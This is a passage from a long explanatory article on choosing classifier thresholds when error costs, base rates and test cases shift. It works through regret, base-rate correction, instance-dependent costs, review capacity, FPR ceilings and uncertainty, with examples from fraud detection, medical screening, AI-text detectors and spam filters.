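B has the smaller worst-case regret, 4,910 compared with 11,090 for A. If every ratio from 10 to 50 is equally likely, B also has the lower average cost, 12,900 compared with 15,990 for A. Sending a random 69% of cases to B and the rest to A would reduce the worst-case regret to about 3,400, but similar cases would then get different decisions.

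These results depend on the assumption that the cost of a false alarm is known and the cost of a miss isn't, but the reverse could be true. In both columns of the next table, the ratio is between 10 and 50, and every value of the uncertain cost is equally likely.

| Per 100,000 cases | False alarm $1, miss $10 to $50 | Miss $50, false alarm $1 to $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, A | $11,090 | $11,090 |
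| Worst-case regret, B | $4,910 | $24,550 |
| Average cost, A | $15,990 | $27,970 |
| Average cost, B | $12,900 | $34,700 |

In the second column, A is better by both rules. Expected cost rises in proportion to each of the two costs, so only their averages matter. In the first column, the average miss costs $30 and a false alarm costs $1, a ratio of 30, so B is better. In the second, a miss costs $50 and the average false alarm costs $3, a ratio of about 17, so A is better. The team should therefore estimate the two costs separately, in the same unit, and divide the average cost of a miss by the average cost of a false alarm, because averaging the possible ratios can give the wrong answer.

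The choice also depends on the weights. If the cost of a false alarm is fixed and every t* between 2.0% and 9.1% is equally likely, instead of every ratio, A has the slightly lower average cost (11,247 against 11,951). A would also do better on Flores and colleagues' range-limited Brier score and log loss.

Minimizing average cost makes sense when the team has some basis for the weights. For example, a company that supplies one model to many clinics may know roughly how their costs vary. Drummond and Holte credit Adams and Hand with the idea of asking experts for a rough probability distribution over the possible conditions of use. This is more informative than assuming all conditions are equally likely.

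Minimizing worst-case regret suits a team that is confident about the limits of the range but has no basis for weighting the values between them. It may also be easier to defend to people who disagree about the costs, because it limits how wrong the choice can be by anyone's estimate. The limits determine which classifier is chosen. With the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1, B has the smaller worst-case regret only if the top of the range is above about 35.

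A more cautious team might minimize the worst-case cost itself. In the first column of the dollar table, that is the same as assuming a miss costs $50, so the rest of the range has no effect. This is reasonable for an organization that could not survive the largest loss, but otherwise it gives too much weight to one extreme.

The team may also be able to keep both classifiers and choose once it knows the costs. In the first column, choosing B now instead of waiting adds an average of about $750 in costs per 100,000 cases, so finding out what a miss costs is worth up to that much.

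## What happens when the base rate or the cases change after testing?

A team usually chooses a classifier on one set of cases and uses it on another. If the base rate changes but the positives and negatives each still look like those in the test, the TPR and FPR at every threshold stay the same. The ROC curve therefore stays the same too, and only the required slope m changes. With C_P/C_N = 50, a team that tested A and B at a base rate of 1% and uses them at 0.1% should switch from B to A, and it can work this out without any new data.

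The cases within a class can also change. The tumours may be smaller than those in the test, or the honest customers may have started shopping abroad. The same threshold then gives a different TPR or FPR, so the ROC curve changes and someone has to measure it again.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A change of mix makes calibrated scores wrong in a predictable way. Let π₀ be the base rate at which the model is calibrated and s the score of a case. As before, the odds s/(1 − s) are π₀/(1 − π₀) times the likelihood ratio of the score. A new base rate, π₁, changes only the first factor, so the corrected probability p satisfies

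p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives a case a score of 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 19 to 99, a probability of 0.16.

The same formula gives the score at which flagging becomes worthwhile. With C_P/C_N = 50, the action threshold t* is 1/51, or odds of 1 to 50. At a 1% base rate, a score from a model calibrated on balanced classes reaches that threshold when its odds are 99/50 = 1.98, which is a score of 0.66. These odds equal m because the odds of such a model's scores are likelihood ratios.

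| Base rate in use | What a balanced-class score of 0.95 becomes | Balanced-class score needed to flag, if C_P/C_N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Error costs can be high if the scores are not corrected and the cut-off is not moved. In the two-normals model at a 1% base rate, applying the 2% threshold to balanced-class scores would flag 83% of the negatives. The cost would be 823 per 1,000 cases, compared with 217 at the best cut-off and 500 for flagging nothing.

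The correction assumes that the scores were already calibrated. If only 90% of the cases that scored 0.95 in the balanced data were positive, the correct probability at a 1% base rate is 8%, about half of what the formula gives.

### Why a balanced benchmark can pick the wrong model

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, because a realistic sample would have too few positives to learn much from. On such a benchmark, B beats A on accuracy (90% against 74.5%) and on F1 (0.90 against 0.66). A team looking for an event that happens once in a thousand cases might well choose B, even though A's expected cost at that base rate is a third of B's when C_P/C_N = 50. Using the right error costs on the benchmark wouldn't help, because with half the cases positive, m is 0.02 and flagging everything would be better than using either classifier.

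A balanced benchmark gives false alarms far too little weight when the target class is rare. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that searches for texts in a rare language and has 99% precision and a 99% TPR on balanced data. If the web holds 10,000 documents in that language among 100 billion, the program finds 9,900 of them, but at an FPR of 0.01% it also flags 10 million others, so only about one flagged document in a thousand is correct. That FPR is optimistic, because the balanced results imply an FPR of 1%, which would produce a billion false positives.

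Recomputing a benchmark result requires the TPR and FPR at each threshold, which don't depend on the mix. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, set out which other measures have this property. The AUC does, and so does the average squared error of the probabilities if it is calculated for positives and negatives separately. Precision, F1 and the ordinary Brier score do not. If a paper reports only precision and the TPR, the FPR can be recovered from the benchmark's own base rate, π₀:

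FPR = π₀/(1 − π₀) × TPR × (1 − precision)/precision

The user can then calculate m for the intended base rate and choose the operating point with the highest TPR − m·FPR. Flagging nothing has a value of 0, and flagging everything has a value of 1 − m. If no operating point has a higher value than both, one of these default policies is at least as good.

Results from the RARE25 challenge can be used to check this arithmetic. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report how well eleven teams' programs detected early cancer in images of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The hidden test set had 3,232 images with early cancer and 23,176 without, so 12% were positive. To imitate routine check-ups, the organisers also drew 1,000 samples, each with all the negatives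 but only one positive per 100 negatives.

The main measure was precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the cancers. The winning team, IMSY, reached 32% on the full test set. The formula gives an FPR of 0.139 × 0.90 × 0.68/0.32, or about 27%. At one positive per 100 negatives, that implies a precision of 3.3%. The median over the organisers' samples was 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. At a precision of 3.5%, acting on the flags is better than ignoring them only if a missed cancer is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

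A change in the base rate can't alter a ranking by precision at a fixed TPR, because the program with the lowest FPR comes first at any base rate. IMSY led on this measure both on the full test set and by the median of the samples. IMSY also had the largest area under the precision-recall curve on the full test set, but another team, UT, had the highest median area in the samples, and IMSY came first in fewer than 1% of them. When positives are rare, this area depends more on false alarms among the highest-scoring images, so UT's program probably made fewer of those.

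Recomputing precision for a new base rate can't make up for a shortage of negatives in the test. A balanced benchmark of 1,000 cases has only 500 negatives. Classifier A would raise about five false alarms on them, but it could easily raise two or nine by chance. At a base rate of 0.1%, two false alarms would imply a precision of 11%, and nine would imply 2.7%.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

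The new base rate is often unknown, because nobody has yet checked which of the new cases are positive. If only the mix has changed, the share of cases that a classifier flags, q, is enough to estimate it. That share is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, so

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If B flags 10.8% of the new cases, the estimated base rate is (0.108 − 0.10)/0.80, or 1%. The 10.8% itself would be far too high an estimate because nearly all of those flags are false alarms.

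In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published another method that uses every score instead of a single threshold. It starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects all the scores for it, and takes their average as the next guess. With B's flags as the only scores and a first guess of 50%, the next guesses are 18.6%, 9.5% and 6.3%, and they eventually settle at 1%.

Both methods are fragile when positives are rare. If B's FPR has risen from 10% to 11% since the test, B will flag 11.8% of cases at a true base rate of 1%, and the estimated base rate will be 2.2%. The same proportional rise for A, from 1% to 1.1%, moves its estimate only to 1.2%, because A has so few false alarms. With 10,000 new cases, random variation also gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for B and 0.25 for A. Labelling 1,000 randomly chosen cases gives a standard error of 0.3 points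 and still works if the FPR has changed.

A classifier can flag more cases either because positives have become more common or because negatives have come to look more like positives. Without labels, the share of cases flagged can't show which change occurred.

### Does the curve stay put?

Webb and Ting (2005) argue in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* that researchers rely too readily on a fixed ROC curve when the base rate changes. They give two conditions under which predictions from the curve should not be trusted.

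First, a class can contain subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones. The test's TPR is 67.5% in a hospital where half the cancers are advanced, but 51% in a screening programme where cancer is rarer and only a fifth of the cancers are advanced. Metz warned about this problem in studies full of advanced cases.

The other condition is that some of the features cause the class. Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get a disease, and a simple classifier flags the smokers.

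| | 20% smoke | 50% smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| TPR | 71% | 91% |
| FPR | 19% | 48% |
| Risk for a smoker | 10% | 10% |

If more people smoke, the base rate of disease rises, but the share of smokers also grows among both the sick and the healthy, so the classifier's operating point moves. The risk for a smoker or a nonsmoker stays the same, so correcting the predicted probabilities for the new base rate would be a mistake. The prior-odds formula would wrongly raise a smoker's risk from 10% to 18%.

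In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) reply that the objection applies mainly to problems where the features cause the class, as smoking does here. In those problems, there is no reason to expect the ROC curve to stay the same when the base rate changes. The curve can stay the same when the class causes the features. A disease causes its symptoms, for example, so an outbreak can produce more patients without changing what the illness looks like. Fawcett and Flach argue that there are real problems of this second type, where the curve should stay the same.

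The reply answers only part of the objection, since an outbreak could also bring milder cases or a new strain. Both sides can accept that a fixed curve is an assumption about how the base rate changed, and that a user needs some reason to believe it. Many real problems also mix causes and effects. A doctor may estimate the chance of heart disease from both smoking, which helps cause it, and chest pain, which results from it. In such cases, users can't rely on either the curve or the probabilities to stay the same.

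### How much medical tests vary

Medical teaching tends to treat the TPR and FPR as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes", but says they can vary indirectly with prevalence.

In 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies of different tests, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis. The association with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of the 23, and in all eight, specificity was lower where the disease was more common. Averaged over all the meta-analyses, specificity was 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of prevalence.

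CT scans for blood clots in the lungs were one of the most extreme cases. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82% across studies, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. TPR/FPR fell from about 25 to 2.4. In a hospital where 25% of scanned patients have a clot, a doctor using the high-prevalence figures would put the chance of a clot after a positive scan at 44%, while the low-prevalence figures give 89%.

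A larger analysis of 6,909 studies found the same pattern for specificity and a clearer one for sensitivity. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a positive case were 47% higher than in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a negative case were 53% lower. A test with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% at low prevalence would then have a TPR of about 85% and an FPR of about 19% at high prevalence.

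Something else must affect both the base rate and the error rates, because the base rate can't cause these differences directly. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models one possibility, in which a disease is defined by a cut-off on a continuous trait, as diabetes is by blood sugar. If the population's average falls, fewer people are above the cut-off and they tend to be only just above it, so a test misses a larger share of them. Healthy people are further below the cut-off, so the test raises fewer false alarms. In this model, sensitivity and specificity vary by 30% and likelihood ratios vary tenfold.

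A looser threshold also raises both the TPR and the FPR, so some of the pattern may come from doctors who call more doubtful scans positive when they expect to see disease. That would be a move along the ROC curve, which a user could undo by agreeing on a stricter standard. The studies don't show how much of the variation comes from this.

### A threshold that failed on new essays

A threshold can transfer badly to new cases. Thorat and Caines set thresholds for two detectors of AI-written text using their own test essays, then tried the detectors on student essays from a new source. The table compares the FPR they aimed for with the FPR they got on the new essays.

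| Intended FPR | Actual FPR, standard training | Actual FPR, other training method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.9% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 15.6% |

The standard detector's thresholds hinted at trouble. On a scale from 0 to 100, it needed a threshold of only 1.19 for an FPR of 1% on the original essays, while the other detector needed 70.48. The standard detector gave nearly all the original human essays scores close to zero, but it didn't do the same for the new ones.

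Correcting for the base rate could not have prevented this, because the FPR is calculated only from human essays. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped the standard detector either, at least among the five thresholds Thorat and Caines tried, because it did worse than guessing at all of them. The other detector was still useful, but less reliable than expected from its thresholds. Thorat and Caines apply its 15.6% FPR to the 75,000 essays that Vanderbilt University submitted to a plagiarism checker in 2022. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 11,700 students' essays, compared with 3,750 at a 5% FPR.

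A change in the cases can also distort estimates of the base rate. About 56% of the new essays were AI-written. Estimating that figure from the share of essays flagged at a threshold of 50, using the error rates from the original test, gives 55% with the second detector but 93% with the standard one. A large disagreement between two classifiers is a useful warning. Agreement between thresholds on a single classifier is weaker evidence that an estimate is right, since the standard detector gives estimates between 93% and 95% at all five of its thresholds.

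### An improvement that came from the threshold

A change in the base rate can also make two models differ for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) tested whether language models' knowledge of medicine could improve a simple statistical model. They asked the language models how strongly each feature should affect the outcome, and pulled the statistical model's coefficients towards the answers. For diabetes, they trained on patients aged up to 29, of whom 21% had diabetes, and tested on older patients, of whom 49.5% did.

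When both models flagged patients at a probability of 50%, the F1 score was about 0.56 for the ordinary model and 0.65 for the one with the added knowledge, a statistically significant gain of 0.089. Langseth and colleagues then set each model's threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on the younger patients, which was 25% for every model. The ordinary model's F1 on the older patients rose to 0.72, and the other model's advantage was no longer significant. None of the eight F1 gains they had found in the diabetes data and a heart disease dataset remained significant.

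The prior-odds formula helps explain why. If the only change had been the share of patients with diabetes, a score of 0.5 from a model trained on the younger patients would mean a 78% chance of diabetes in an older one. A threshold of 50% was therefore much too strict, and the model with the added knowledge benefited because it tended to give more extreme probabilities. The 78% is a rough estimate, since older patients also differ in their other features.

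The added knowledge may still be useful. In the heart disease data it reduced log loss, which doesn't depend on the threshold, by more than 10% on average. But the F1 scores at a 50% threshold mostly measured how close 50% was to a sensible threshold for each model on the new patients.

### Measuring again

Once some labels are available, the AUC can help tell the two changes apart. A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect it, so if it falls by more than chance would explain, the cases have changed. In the RARE25 challenge, UT's program had an average AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, which came from two Dutch hospitals, but only 0.771 on a separate development set. The program still finished second in the final test, but its cross-validation results were a poor guide to how it would do on unfamiliar images.

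Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend planning for such changes by deciding what will be new when the model is used. If the model will be used at a new hospital, it has to be tested on hospitals whose patients were all left out of training. Mixing every hospital's patients into both the training and test data can give a stable result that doesn't measure how well the model works at a new hospital, and repeating the test with different random splits won't reveal the problem.

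When positives are rare, a user who receives a finished model can check its FPR without much work, because negatives are easy to find. Testing the standard detector on 20 human essays from the new source would have revealed its high FPR, since it would have flagged about 19 of them. Checking the TPR takes more work, because at a 1% base rate, finding 100 positives at random means labelling about 10,000 cases. Labelling only the flagged cases is much quicker, but it can't show how many positives the classifier missed.

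## When does the expected-cost calculation give the wrong answer?

New labels can correct an out-of-date TPR, FPR or base rate, but the expected-cost formula also depends on several assumptions. It assigns the same cost to every miss and the same cost to every false alarm, then adds those costs together. It also assumes that someone can act on every flag and that nobody changes their behaviour in response.

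### Errors of the same type with different costs

In Elkan's card-payment example, the right threshold depends on the size of the payment. For a payment of x dollars, it is

t* = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The fraud probability above which the bank should refuse a payment falls from 50% for the smallest payments to just under 2% for the largest. Suppose a model gives a $1,000 payment and a $100 payment the same 8% chance of being fraudulent. Refusing the larger one saves the bank $44.80 on average, while refusing the smaller one costs it $10.64. A single threshold leads to the same decision for both payments, so one decision must be wrong. Giving each case its own threshold solves this problem. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020) does this for bank transfers.

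*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) derives a similar rule for deciding which Amazon orders to investigate. Suppose the profit margin is 10%, an investigation costs $5, and annoying an honest customer costs $10. The threshold probability of fraud is then 57% for a $20 order, 23% for a $100 order and 11% for a $1,000 order. Orders under $5.56 are never worth investigating, because the investigation costs more than the fraud. Butler and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the price by the probability of fraud, because that would hold up almost every expensive order.

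The formula counts every honest order that Amazon investigates as a lost sale. This matters a lot for expensive orders. If all those sales went through after the check, the threshold for a $1,000 order would be 1.6% instead of 11%.

A user can also tune a single threshold to maximize the total payoff. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, does this for card payments of all sizes. This method works even if the model's probabilities are poor, but it gives up some of the possible gain because the best threshold depends on the payment's size. With the guide's costs, the best threshold is 8% for a €10 payment and 2.3% for a €1,000 one.

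For classifiers that give only a yes or no, Provost and Fawcett suggest duplicating test cases in proportion to their costs. The two fraud detectors faced 90 small frauds and 10 large ones, and each large fraud cost ten times as much as a small one. Counting each large fraud ten times changes the detectors' TPRs from 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.47 and 0.89, so the better detector now has the higher TPR. The drawback is that the ten large frauds then carry more than half the weight. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes the extreme case, where a few huge cases make up most of the total cost and the number of errors hardly matters.

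Often there is no record of what an error costs. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) instead weight each error by how strongly human annotators agreed on the label. If all ten annotators call a comment toxic, passing it is a clear mistake, but if they split six to four, either label is defensible. The weight is the absolute value of ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)), so an error on the unanimous comment counts about seven times as much as one on the split comment.

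On a large set of online comments, a simple model based on word frequencies misclassified 5.3%, and a fine-tuned language model misclassified 4.7%. When comments were weighted by how sure annotators felt about them, both models had an error rate of 1.8%. The language model's lower unweighted error rate therefore brought little improvement on the comments that annotators felt sure about. These weights only approximate harm, since a comment that divides annotators may still hurt its target.

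### Limited time for review

A fraud team with time for only K reviews can't judge each case separately, because reviewing one case means leaving another unreviewed. It should review the K cases with the largest expected saving, pC_P − (1 − p)C_N. These are the K cases with the highest probabilities of fraud if all misses cost the same and all false alarms cost the same, but otherwise the order can differ. By Elkan's figures, a $1,000 payment with an 8% chance of fraud should come before a $100 payment with a 40% chance, because refusing the first saves an expected $44.80 and refusing the second saves $34.80.

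Provost and Fawcett show how to find the best operating point on the ROC graph. With P positives and N negatives, a classifier uses the team's whole capacity when

TPR·P + FPR·N = K

This line replaces the iso-performance line. It slopes downwards because fewer false positives are allowed as true positives increase, and the best point is where it crosses the ROC convex hull.

Suppose the team has 100,000 cases, a base rate of 1% and time for 5,000 reviews. A flags 1,490 cases and B flags 10,800. The line crosses the hull between them, at an FPR of 0.044 and a TPR of 0.65. The team can reach that point by sending a random 38% of cases to B and the rest to A, which catches about 651 positives. A alone would catch 500, and reviewing a random 5,000 of B's flags would catch only 417.

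Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit that remains under such a limit the "realized net benefit". With C_P/C_N = 50, it is 564 true positives per 100,000 cases in this example, compared with 702 if the team could review all of B's flags. Reaching 702 would take 5,800 more reviews. Each would save 1.2 times the cost of a false alarm, so the team should pay at most that much per extra review, on top of any review time already included in C_N.

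Provost and Fawcett point out that a change in the number of cases alone can change which classifier is best. With 40,000 cases, B flags 4,320 and the team can review them all. With 400,000, A by itself flags 5,960, so the team has no use for B.

If the team will definitely review K cases, it doesn't need costs to rank models. Each extra catch replaces a false alarm, so the best model is the one with the most positives in its top K. Flores and colleagues show that precision, TPR and net benefit all rank models the same way in this situation. Costs still determine whether the team should use its whole capacity. In the flight-delay comparison, for example, 20,000 reviews would have lost money.

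### Costs that don't add up

Deciding each case separately also requires the costs to be additive, which Flores and colleagues state as an assumption. False alarms can easily violate this assumption. The thousandth may take no longer to dismiss than the first, but it can lead staff to ignore the next alert, which might be real.

Suppose each false alarm lowers the share of alerts that staff act on by 0.004 percentage points, and costs 1 even if staff ignore it. The table gives the results per 100,000 cases at a 1% base rate, with C_P = 50.

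| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if staff act on every alert | 25,990 | 14,900 |
| Share of alerts that staff ignore | 4% | 40% |
| Positives that staff act on | 480 | 544 |
| Cost including ignored alerts | 26,980 | 32,720 |

B still leads to more catches, but no longer enough to offset its false alarms. Raising C_N doesn't quite fix the formula, because the harm depends on how many real alerts there are to ignore. Starting from A, one more false alarm adds a direct cost of 1 and an indirect cost of about 1 from real alerts that staff then ignore. The indirect cost would be higher starting from a classifier with more catches.

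The iso-performance lines are then no longer straight, but the convex hull is still useful. Provost and Fawcett prove that some point on the hull does at least as well as every known classifier, for any measure that never gets worse when the TPR rises or the FPR falls. That point may be a mixture of two classifiers instead of a corner. To find it, the user needs to know how staff respond to different numbers of alerts, which probably requires a trial.

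The benefits of correct detections can also overlap. If a thief makes ten payments with one stolen card, catching the first may prevent the other nine. Catching all ten separately is then worth little more than catching the first, so a bank would do better to count cards than payments.

### People who react to the threshold

A classifier can change the base rate that made it the right choice. Suppose a bank uses B, and fraud falls from 1% of payments to 0.4% because thieves expect B to catch them. At 0.4%, A is slightly cheaper than B, so the bank would switch to A if it followed the formula. If the thieves then return, the bank's costs will more than double. The mistake was to compare both classifiers at the same base rate, because the base rate depends on which classifier the bank uses.

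Thieves can also change their behaviour to avoid detection, which lowers the TPR. Butler and colleagues describe how thieves probe a system for gaps, so that fraudulent orders gather just below the threshold. *FraudFox* therefore gives more weight to orders near the threshold when it updates its model. An order at distance D gets a weight of β·exp(−αD), where the user can tune α and β. The system can also give more weight to recent orders, so that old patterns gradually lose influence.

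Amazon uses *FraudFox*, and Butler and colleagues report a visible fall in losses. But they compare losses with and without the system's continuously updated blend of fraud signals, so the result doesn't show how much the extra weight near the threshold contributed.

scikit-learn recommends confirming any estimated saving with a live trial that assigns cases to different policies. This would capture some reactions that historical data can't show. It could still mislead a bank whose thieves can tell which policy applies to them, because they would move to the weaker one.

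### A ceiling instead of a price

Some users follow the Neyman–Pearson rule, setting a maximum FPR and choosing the classifier with the highest TPR within that limit. *SAGE* (2026), a fraud-detection system built around a language model, combines a tight limit on false alarms with a minimum TPR. Such limits can conflict. No mixture of A and B has an FPR of at most 1% and a TPR of at least 60%, so a user who wanted both would have to give one up.

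Any ceiling that limits the user's choice also implies a price. The slope of the hull at the ceiling is the gain in TPR that the user turns down for each unit of added FPR. Setting m equal to that slope gives

C_P/C_N = (1 − π) / (π × slope)

The bank with a 5% ceiling uses a mixture of A and B, where the hull's slope is 4.44. At a 1% base rate, it is acting as if a miss were 22 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ceiling were 1%, the bank would use A alone, which is a corner of the hull and so is consistent with any ratio from 2 to 22.

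A smooth curve gives one ratio for each ceiling. These are the results for the two-normals model.

| Ceiling on FPR | TPR | Slope | Implied C_P/C_N at a 1% base rate | Implied C_P/C_N at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 65 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1% | 37% | 14 | 7 | 70 |
| 5% | 64% | 3.6 | 27 | 275 |
| 10% | 76% | 1.8 | 56 | 569 |

The cost ratio implied by a ceiling on the false-positive rate depends heavily on the base rate. That may count against ceilings, but minimizing expected cost has a similar problem, because it makes an innocent person's risk of being flagged depend on the base rate. With a cost ratio of 50, the best cut-off in this model wrongly flags 0.6% of innocent people when one person in 1,000 is guilty, and 9% when one in 100 is. Their risk rises more than tenfold because of what other people have done. Anyone who believes that innocent people have a right not to be treated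 as suspects will find this hard to accept. A ceiling limits the risk whatever the base rate.

It also matters who bears the errors. A patient who risks a false alarm in cancer screening might also benefit because the test could find their cancer. When a detector wrongly accuses a student of using AI, that student gains little or nothing from the cheating it catches, but the expected-cost calculation lets a large enough benefit to others outweigh any harm to the student. A ceiling on the false positive rate is also practical when people can't agree on costs, because they can check that rate without agreeing on how bad a miss is.

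These are good reasons to have a ceiling, but the people who set it should still state the trade-off it implies between false alarms and missed cases. With a 1% ceiling and a 1% base rate, loosening the cut-off slightly would catch one more positive for about every seven extra false alarms. Many people would refuse that trade if the positive were a cheating student, but few would if it were a treatable cancer. Someone who defends the ceiling as a right doesn't have to justify it by this trade-off, but should know how many cases it misses.

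Stating the implied trade-off between false alarms and missed fraud can also reveal an odd result of using the same ceiling everywhere. Suppose two offices both have a 1% ceiling on the false-alarm rate, but fraud is ten times as common at the first. Loosening the threshold there and tightening it at the second could catch more fraud with the same total number of false alarms. But honest customers of the first office would then face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than those of the second. The ROC curve and the implied trade-off don't determine whether that is fair.

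### Holding the false positive rate to a target

A threshold that meets a ceiling on test data may exceed it on new cases. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, try to prevent this in a filter for phishing and spam. They first fix the model, then use it to score 2,000 legitimate emails that they have set aside. For each new email they calculate

p = (1 + number of those emails that score at least as high) / 2,001

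To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, the filter flags the new email if p is at most 0.01, which means that no more than 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high. If the new email is also legitimate and comes from the same mix as those 2,000, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 2,001, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, and ties can only lower it.

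Bista and colleagues compared this method with thresholds they chose on a separate validation set to meet the same ceiling. They used BERT, an older language model that they trained for the task, and two general-purpose models without extra training.

| Model | FPR, ordinary threshold | TPR, ordinary threshold | FPR, *ConformalGuard* | TPR, *ConformalGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
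| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three models stayed below the ceiling with *ConformalGuard*, but the trade-off between misses and false alarms varied. At a base rate of 2%, the stricter threshold for Claude lowers expected cost only if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. For GPT-4o, a miss must be less than about twice as bad. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this use.

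The general-purpose models gave very coarse scores. Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Many emails therefore had the same score, and no threshold could separate them. GPT-4o had no usable setting between FPRs of 0.1% and 1.5%. Averaging three GPT-4o runs with some randomness produced 105 different values and raised its TPR to 73.2%, at an FPR of 0.5%.

*ConformalGuard*'s advantage is that it can set the threshold before the test labels are available. It doesn't improve the model's ranking, so an ordinary threshold set at the same point would flag the same emails. The 1% guarantee applies to the average FPR over all the sets of legitimate emails that the user might have collected. When Bista and colleagues used only 100 emails with BERT, the FPR had a mean of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some sets must have led to an FPR above 1%. They recommend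 using at least 1,000 emails.

The guarantee fails if the legitimate emails change. Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold using Enron emails, and the model's FPR was then 2.1% on legitimate emails from another collection.

### How far off can the measured rates be?

Even without such a change, a test gives only an estimate of the FPR. Suppose A's FPR of 1% comes from 10 false alarms among 1,000 negative cases. Baygin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a rate like this. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

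[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of 0.54% to 1.83% for A's FPR. If A's TPR is exactly 0.50, its ratio of TPR to FPR could be between 27 and 92, compared with the measured 50. With C_P/C_N = 50, the lowest base rate at which A beats flagging nothing could be between 0.02% and 0.07%.

The same error has much less effect on the choice between A and B. Their FPRs are nine percentage points apart, so with an error of less than one point in A's FPR, the base rate at which the better choice changes stays between 0.41% and 0.47%. Errors in the estimated TPRs may be a bigger problem because positives are usually scarce. With 100 positive test cases, the 95% interval is 40% to 60% for A's TPR and 83% to 94% for B's.

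### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Picking the best of several results adds another error, which usually makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true TPR of 0.80 and the same FPR, and each is tested on 100 positives. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will have a measured TPR of about 0.87. The convex hull will pass through that point, even though the classifier is no better than the others.

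The ROC convex hull can make random guessing look better than chance. If random scores rank one positive and one negative, the AUC is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it averages 0.5. The area under the hull is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, because the hull always includes the diagonal, so it averages 0.75. This overestimate shrinks as the number of test cases grows.

Choosing a threshold has the same problem, and it is worse if the model was trained on the cases used to choose it. scikit-learn's guide shows this with the German credit data. When the threshold was tuned on the same loan applications used to train the model, a wide range of thresholds seemed to cost almost nothing.

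The solution is to test the final choice on data that wasn't used to make it. *SecureBank* (2025), a design for a banking security system, does this, assigning a cost of 50 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm. It tries every distinct score in the validation data as a threshold, keeps the one with the lowest total cost, and applies it once to separate test data. On the validation data, that threshold missed 13 of 98 frauds and raised 34 false alarms, for a total cost of 684. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 8% to 21%, so the expected cost of the misses alone in another sample with 98 frauds could be from about 390 to 1,050.

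The threshold with the lowest cost on validation data may not have the lowest cost on test data. Baygin and colleagues simulated 2,000 validation cases and 2,000 test cases, with a base rate of 10% and a miss costing 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold that minimized cost on the validation data had a cost of 279.5 per 1,000 test cases. Another threshold, chosen to give a TPR of at least 0.95 on the validation data, had a cost of 274.0.

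On the 2,000 test cases, the cost-minimizing threshold missed 16 positives and raised 239 false alarms, for a total cost of 559. The threshold chosen for a high TPR missed 10 and raised 348, for a total of 548. The gap of 11 is less than the cost of one miss, so it doesn't show that aiming for a high TPR is the better method. Both thresholds had much lower costs than the default of 50%, at about 280 and 274 per 1,000 cases compared with 414.

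When two classifiers are tested on the same cases, it is best to estimate the uncertainty in their cost difference directly. Paired resampling does this by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the test cases, with replacement, and calculating both classifiers' costs on it. The spread of the differences across samples shows the uncertainty. Cases that are hard for both classifiers affect both costs, so much of the chance variation cancels in the difference.

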